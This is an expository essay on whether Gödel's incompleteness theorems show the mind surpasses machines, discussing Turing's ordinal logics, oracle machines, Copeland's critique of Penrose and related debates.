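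In 1962 Feferman obtained a much stronger result, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*. At each step, his extensions add the stronger principle that whenever the system proves a formula of a given number, the formula is true of that number. Each true sentence of arithmetic is provable in at least one of these extensions. This does not prove rationalistic optimism, because it guarantees only that a suitable extension exists, and someone still has to recognise it.

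One could justify each step by moving to a new theory only after an earlier one has proved that the description really describes an ordinal. Logicians call such a series autonomous. As a commenter on Zach's *Ordinal Logics* notes, an autonomous series, unlike Turing's and Feferman's, yields a formal theory. It therefore has its own Gödel sentence, and Gödel's objection to a mechanical plan applies to it.

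So a mind that always chose the right extension could reach every truth of arithmetic, even though it was a machine at each stage. Turing assigned this choice to intuition, which he described in 1939 as making spontaneous judgements that are "often but by no means invariably correct".

### Whether chance could supply the uncomputability

Copeland's guess that the uncomputability comes from randomness has some merit. If you toss a fair coin for ever, the resulting sequence is almost certainly uncomputable. Each infinite sequence has probability zero, and there are only as many computable sequences as whole numbers, so their probabilities add up to zero.

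But optimism requires the mind to produce right answers, not just any uncomputable sequence. For example, it would eventually have to settle every digit of Turing's sequence δ from 1936. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that tossing a fair coin does not help with such a task. If a machine with a coin has any chance above zero of computing a particular sequence, a Turing machine without a coin can compute it too.

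To see why, suppose a coin-tossing machine had a better than even chance of printing δ. An ordinary Turing machine could then work through all possible runs of tosses, at greater and greater lengths, until runs with a combined probability above one half had produced the same first n digits. These must be the first n digits of δ, since all other outcomes together have a probability below one half. If the chance of printing δ were smaller but not zero, some run of opening tosses would raise it above one half, and one could write that run into the machine's table. Either way, a Turing machine would compute δ, which is impossible. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number could do more, but the uncomputability would then come from the bias and not from chance.

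So a mechanical plan with a fair coin will almost certainly produce an uncomputable history, but it has zero probability of producing error-free stages that together settle every digit of δ. Copeland's guess explains how a mind's development might be uncomputable, but not how the mind could satisfy rationalistic optimism, which was the reason for thinking its development uncomputable.

Lucas had also considered machines that choose at random between permitted steps, for example by counting how many radium atoms have decayed. As long as none of the steps leads to inconsistency, a single formal system covers everything such a machine could prove, whatever choices it makes. He concedes that nobody can outwit a machine to the extent that it acts at random, but doubts that it would then give "a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour".

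Turing's learning machines have teachers as well as random elements, and a teacher can supply correct answers. But the question then becomes whether the teacher's corrections follow a computable rule. If they do, teacher and pupil together are one machine; otherwise, the uncomputability was already in the teacher's mind.

### Gödel's charge of a philosophical error

Gödel thought that Turing had overlooked the development of the mind altogether. Wilfrid Hodges (1998) relates in *Turing's philosophical error?* that Gödel praised Turing's work but spent much of his career looking for gaps in the argument. In a 1972 note headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work", Gödel took the 1936 paper to argue that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. He objected that mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He wrote that we may have only finitely many abstract terms at each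 stage, but their number and precision may grow without limit.

Gödel's example was the axioms of infinity in set theory, which assert that larger and larger infinite sets exist. He held that these axioms only make explicit what is already in the concept of set. A systematic way of finding ever stronger axioms might therefore be a procedure that people could carry out but no machine could.

This is close to the picture that Copeland attributes to Turing. In *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013), Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir defend Turing against the charge. They cite his remark, in the paper Gödel was criticising, about the new methods needed for δ. If people could always find the next method, the sequence of methods would have to be uncomputable, since a machine that generated it could compute δ. Although the remark is hedged, it shows that Turing had not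 confined the mind to one fixed procedure.

Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, also rejects the charge, but for a different reason. He thinks Gödel mistook the purpose of the 1936 analysis, which concerned only people calculating by rote. Turing did treat the mind as static there, and was right to, because following a mechanical procedure should not add to one's understanding. Sieg's defence is more secure because it does not require Turing to have had a theory of mental development in 1936. Sieg finds the developing mind in Turing's postwar work on machines that learn and interact with their surroundings.

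According to Sieg, both men thought that the step from one formal theory to a stronger one is not mechanical. Gödel hoped for a uniform method, in which each new axiom unfolds the same concept of set. Turing's learners would instead take steps that depend on the particular situation, with some help from chance. This difference affects Turing's reply to the Mathematical Objection because, as Sieg points out, Turing did not prove that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. If people had a non-mechanical procedure of the kind Gödel described, the objection would succeed. But Gödel conceded that the process was not yet a "well-defined procedure", and that making it one would take a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

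## Oracle machines and the case against Penrose

In his 1998 paper, Copeland argues that even if no Turing machine could match the mind, the mind might still be a machine, though one more powerful than any computer. Turing described such machines in his 1938 doctoral thesis and called them O-machines.

### A Turing machine with an oracle

An O-machine, or oracle machine, is a Turing machine with an added basic operation, the oracle, that returns values of a function no Turing machine can compute. Copeland's main example is the halting function H. H(x,y) is 1 if the x-th Turing machine eventually halts when it starts with the number y on its tape, and 0 if it runs for ever. As Copeland describes it, a call to the oracle has four steps:

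1. The machine writes x and y on its tape, with a special symbol to mark where the input begins and ends.
2. An instruction puts the machine into its call state, which delivers the marked input to the oracle.
3. The oracle puts the machine into one of two further states, the 1-state or the 0-state, depending on the value of H(x,y).
4. The machine carries on with whatever its program prescribes for that state.

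For example, let x be a machine that looks for solutions to Turing's puzzle about sums of digits. The oracle returns 1 for a search that starts from 51, and 0 for one that starts from 82. The self-correcting machine based on Putnam's and Gold's idea would eventually give the same answers, but only the oracle's are final.

Turing did not explain how an oracle could work. Copeland points out that Turing had not explained in 1936 how a physical device would read or write symbols either. In both cases Turing wanted to classify mathematical problems, and it did not matter whether anyone could build the machines.

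### Five hypotheses about the brain

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had distinguished three views of how the mind is related to computation. Copeland adds two, the last in this list:

1. The brain is a computer, equivalent to some Turing machine.
2. The brain is not a computer, but a Turing machine could simulate its activity perfectly, as it supposedly could a hurricane.
3. No computing machine could simulate all of the brain's cognitive activity.
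4. The brain is an O-machine.
5. The brain is not an O-machine, but an O-machine could simulate its cognitive activity perfectly and a Turing machine could not.

Copeland thinks only evidence can decide whether a Turing machine could simulate the brain. There are no more Turing machines than whole numbers, but vastly more functions on the whole numbers, so Turing machines can compute almost none of these functions. It is logically possible for a physical process to follow a function that no Turing machine can compute.

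Copeland adds that the universal Turing machine, which can do the work of every other Turing machine, also once seemed impossible to build. Turing's friend Robin Gandy told Copeland that Turing had said it would need to be as big as the Albert Hall, though Hodges attributes this remark to the economist David Champernowne. Electronics later made such machines practical, and Copeland suggests that engineers might one day build O-machines. The comparison is weak because any clerk in 1936 could already perform each step of a Turing machine, but nobody has ever performed an oracle's step.

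### The Church-Turing thesis and Searle

The Church-Turing thesis claims only that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a human clerk can calculate by rote with paper and pencil. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Copeland distinguishes it from "thesis M", the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate from finite data and a finite program. The Church-Turing thesis does not imply thesis M, because a machine might have a basic operation that no clerk can perform. Many philosophers have nevertheless thought that the Church-Turing thesis settles the matter in favour of Turing machines. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, wrote that Turing's results show that a standard computer can compute any rule-governed function, but Turing proved that no such computer can compute the halting function, which is well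 defined.

Some dispute Copeland's history. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) calls the misunderstanding "alleged" and treats the reading that Copeland rejects as the traditional one. Hodges cites a 1937 review in which the logician Alonzo Church defined computability in terms of any machine of finite size with finite parts, and mentioned the human calculator only as a special case. Copeland thinks Church meant machines that imitate a human calculator. Church's wording favours Hodges, but this would not make thesis M true, because a claim about all possible machines needs support from physics, whoever first made it.

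The philosopher John Searle argued from the Church-Turing thesis that a computer could simulate the brain, since it could simulate anything that can be described precisely as a series of steps. Copeland replies that an O-machine also works in precise steps, and no Turing machine can simulate it. He also thinks that Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, does not work against the hypothesis that the brain is an O-machine. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The experiment requires a person who can perform every step of the program, and nobody can perform an oracle's step. Searle could put a box containing an oracle in the room, but then the person would no longer perform every step. Copeland's reply shows only that the Chinese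 room leaves open whether an O-machine would understand anything.

### Whether an oracle could exist in nature

Hodges objects to treating an oracle as a component like the part of a Turing machine that reads a symbol. He calls an oracle infinitely more powerful than anything a modern computer can do, and says that O-machines are only partly mechanical. Turing declined to go into the nature of the oracle "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". But he also called O-machines "a new kind of machine", and Copeland notes that Turing often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine. If he did so when he said that an oracle cannot be a machine, he meant only that no Turing machine can do an oracle's job, which follows from the definition. It is unclear from the text whether Turing thought that some other physical device could.

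The logician Martin Davis made a different objection in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). He argued that the proposed devices give uncomputable results only because someone has supplied them with uncomputable numbers. Copeland himself describes such a machine in *The Broad Conception of Computation*. It adds two uncomputable numbers whose infinitely many digits are already on its tape. The sum can be uncomputable too, but the machine only does ordinary addition. One could likewise store the halting function in the digits of an electric charge, but something would have to set the charge to exactly that value, and reading it would require unlimited precision.

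Physics contains some uncomputable mathematics. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave can have a computable starting state and an uncomputable later one. However, their result is about an equation, and *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) points out that a process may be uncomputable in one model and computable in a more accurate one. *Hypercomputation* also distinguishes uncomputable processes that merely occur in nature from those that a machine could harness.

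It is also hard to see how anyone could recognise an oracle, because a Turing machine could have produced any finite list of its answers. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) answers a similar worry by comparing computability with determinism. No experiment directly shows that the world is deterministic, but we can confirm a theory in other ways and then prove that the theory is deterministic. This is a good answer for someone who has such a theory, but Penrose concedes that the theory he needs has not yet been discovered.

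Copeland holds that it remains an "open empirical question" whether any machine that obeys the actual laws of physics can outdo a Turing machine. Nobody has refuted this modest claim, but *Practical intractability* (2012) argues that any precise proposal for such a machine is physically impossible under current theories, and Copeland offers no evidence that the brain contains an oracle. His case against Penrose does not require the brain to contain one, because it depends only on the mathematics of O-machines, which is not in dispute.

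### Penrose's concession

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose concludes that mathematicians use no procedure they could know to be sound. Some three hundred pages later, on pages 380 and 381, he concedes that his arguments work against oracle machines "almost without change".

To see why, suppose that every machine on the list of Turing machines can call the oracle for H. Suppose also that mathematicians have a sound procedure F for showing that the computations of these machines never halt, and that F can call the oracle too. Some machine on the new list, say the k-th, then carries out F(n,n) for every n. It follows as before that F(k,k) never halts and that F cannot establish this, although anyone who knows F to be sound can. The oracle does not help, because H covers only ordinary Turing machines and the k-th machine can call the oracle. Hodges notes that Turing had already applied his own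 incompleteness argument to oracle machines in 1939.

A stronger oracle would help with these questions, but not with questions about itself. Copeland calls a machine with an oracle for H a first-order O-machine. A second-order O-machine has an oracle that determines whether any given first-order machine halts, and so on. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, illustrates the difference. For any number n, a first-order machine can determine whether a search for a pair above n would ever halt. It can check this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt if it finds a search that never would. This machine halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so a second-order machine can settle the conjecture with one call to its oracle. Turing's own oracle was already this strong, since it determined whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits.

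The orders of oracle machines continue beyond the finite numbers into the ordinals, and the diagonal construction works at each order. Penrose calls the result "rather alarming", because it suggests that the missing physics he proposes must go beyond every computable order.

### Something that is just different

Penrose then suggests a way to avoid this difficulty. His conclusion does not imply that human insight could solve every instance of the halting problem, so the new physics need not be even as powerful as a first-order O-machine. The only requirement is that it not be equivalent to any specific oracle machine, and it might be "something that is just different".

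Copeland tries to make sense of this with degrees, which logicians use to compare the difficulty of problems. Two problems have the same degree if an oracle for either would enable a machine to solve the other. Richard Friedberg proved in 1957 that some degrees lie strictly between those of the computable problems and the halting problem. An oracle for a problem of such a degree would enable a machine to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, but not the halting problem. Copeland thinks that, for all anyone knows, the physics of the mind might have one of these intermediate degrees.

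But this does not help Penrose. The construction still works with an oracle of intermediate degree in place of H. It requires only that one can list the machines with the oracle and that F is one of them. So if the Gödelian argument is sound, mathematicians do not use a knowably sound procedure of this kind either. Copeland ends by asking what knowably sound procedure they could be using.

In his 1996 reply, Penrose accepts that the argument also applies to oracle machines. He writes that the missing theory must be "beyond (or at least different from)" oracle computation, and cannot be an oracle theory of any computable order. He concludes that understanding is "something very mysterious", which Copeland calls a platitude.

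### Whether Penrose needs optimism

In 2008 Copeland also objected that Penrose abandons rationalistic optimism, the belief that the mind can in principle settle every mathematical question, when he allows that human insight may not solve every instance of the halting problem. In Copeland's view, Penrose thereby gives up the main idea behind the argument.

That would be a serious criticism of Gödel's version, which needs optimism as a premise. But Penrose's argument needs only the premise that mathematicians could know that their own procedure is sound. The contradiction then arises from a single question, even if they are unable to answer countless others.

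Penrose has some sympathy with optimism. He recalls that before he studied Gödel's theorem at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, he was disturbed by the thought that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason. He was "enormously gratified" to learn that the theorem did not show this. This explains why he found the argument attractive, but he does not use optimism as a premise.

His later work confirms this. In *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind*, Penrose (2016) introduces a "cautious oracle" as a somewhat closer model of human mathematical ability. He had explained in his *Foreword to A Computable Universe* (2012) that one can ask this oracle any question of arithmetic. It may answer "true" or "false", always correctly, report that it cannot answer, or never reply. A mind like this need not satisfy optimism, but the diagonal construction still applies to machines that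 consult the oracle. If the oracle never replies, the machine that called it never halts.

### Whether the regress refutes the argument

One can say without contradiction that mathematicians use no knowably sound procedure of any order. Lucas could welcome this result, since he concluded in 1961 that no scientific enquiry can exhaust the human mind. It is a much bigger problem for Penrose, because he wants a physical theory of the mind. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposes that uncomputable events occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells, when a quantum superposition reduces to a single outcome. A theory of these events must also explain an ability that no oracle machine of any computable order captures.

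However, the regress would refute a bolder version of Penrose's conclusion. Penrose assumes an ideal notion of humanly accessible proof, at least for statements that a given Turing machine computation never halts. The statements that people could prove in this sense form a definite set, so one can define an oracle that returns 1 for statements in the set and 0 for all others. A machine with this oracle would give exactly the verdicts that mathematicians could reach. (If the set is computable, an ordinary Turing machine would do.) So no valid argument from Penrose's assumptions can show that the mathematicians' verdicts differ from those of every possible machine, oracle machines included.

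Copeland's 1998 paper keeps Penrose's qualification that the procedure must be knowably sound, but his 2008 paper sometimes drops it. He writes there that wherever Penrose draws a circle around the problems that the mind can solve, the Gödelian argument will show that "that is not the mind". Penrose's argument rules out only the circles that mathematicians could know to be sound. If it ruled out every circle, it would be faulty, since one of them must be right.

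This qualification also makes the regress less automatic than Copeland suggests. Penrose describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts all and only the true statements of the form "this Turing machine computation never halts". The reasoner can consistently trust its own soundness, because the diagonal construction yields a statement about a machine that uses the reasoner as an oracle, and the reasoner gives no verdicts on such machines. The argument therefore applies to oracle machines of a given order only if mathematicians also reach verdicts about machines of that order. That is plausible for H, which they can define, but most oracles have no finite description. If a brain relied on one of these, mathematicians could perhaps never state the Gödelian truth that was supposed to show they can do more than a machine with that oracle.

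The argument assumes at every level that mathematicians could know their method to be sound, so this premise is the most likely to be at fault. Suppose physicists found Penrose's theory, and it fully described the process behind mathematical insight, including insight about machines that use this process as an oracle. If mathematicians could know that the process never yields a falsehood, the diagonal construction would show that it was not their whole method. If they could not know this, they would be relying on a process without being able to know it was sound, which is what Chalmers says we should expect if human reasoning is a sound formal system. Penrose cannot allow this possibility for his own physics and exclude it for computers on Gödelian grounds alone.

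He has other grounds for treating them differently. In 1996 he argues that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", so their methods ought to be knowable. He also finds it incredible that natural selection gave our ancestors an algorithm for mathematics far beyond what they needed. He thinks selection could more easily have favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. These considerations may carry some weight, but they are claims about psychology and evolution. A general ability might also be computational, and its usefulness to our ancestors does not show whether its results in advanced mathematics are knowably sound.

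Penrose's best defence may be to deny that understanding is a fixed process. In the 2012 foreword, he describes it as a never-ending ability to "stand back" and contemplate whatever structure one had considered before, though he finds it hard to imagine how a physical theory could include this. This view is close to Copeland's multi-machine picture, in which every stage of the mind is equivalent to an ordinary Turing machine. An ability to stand back therefore does not by itself show that any stage needs new physics.
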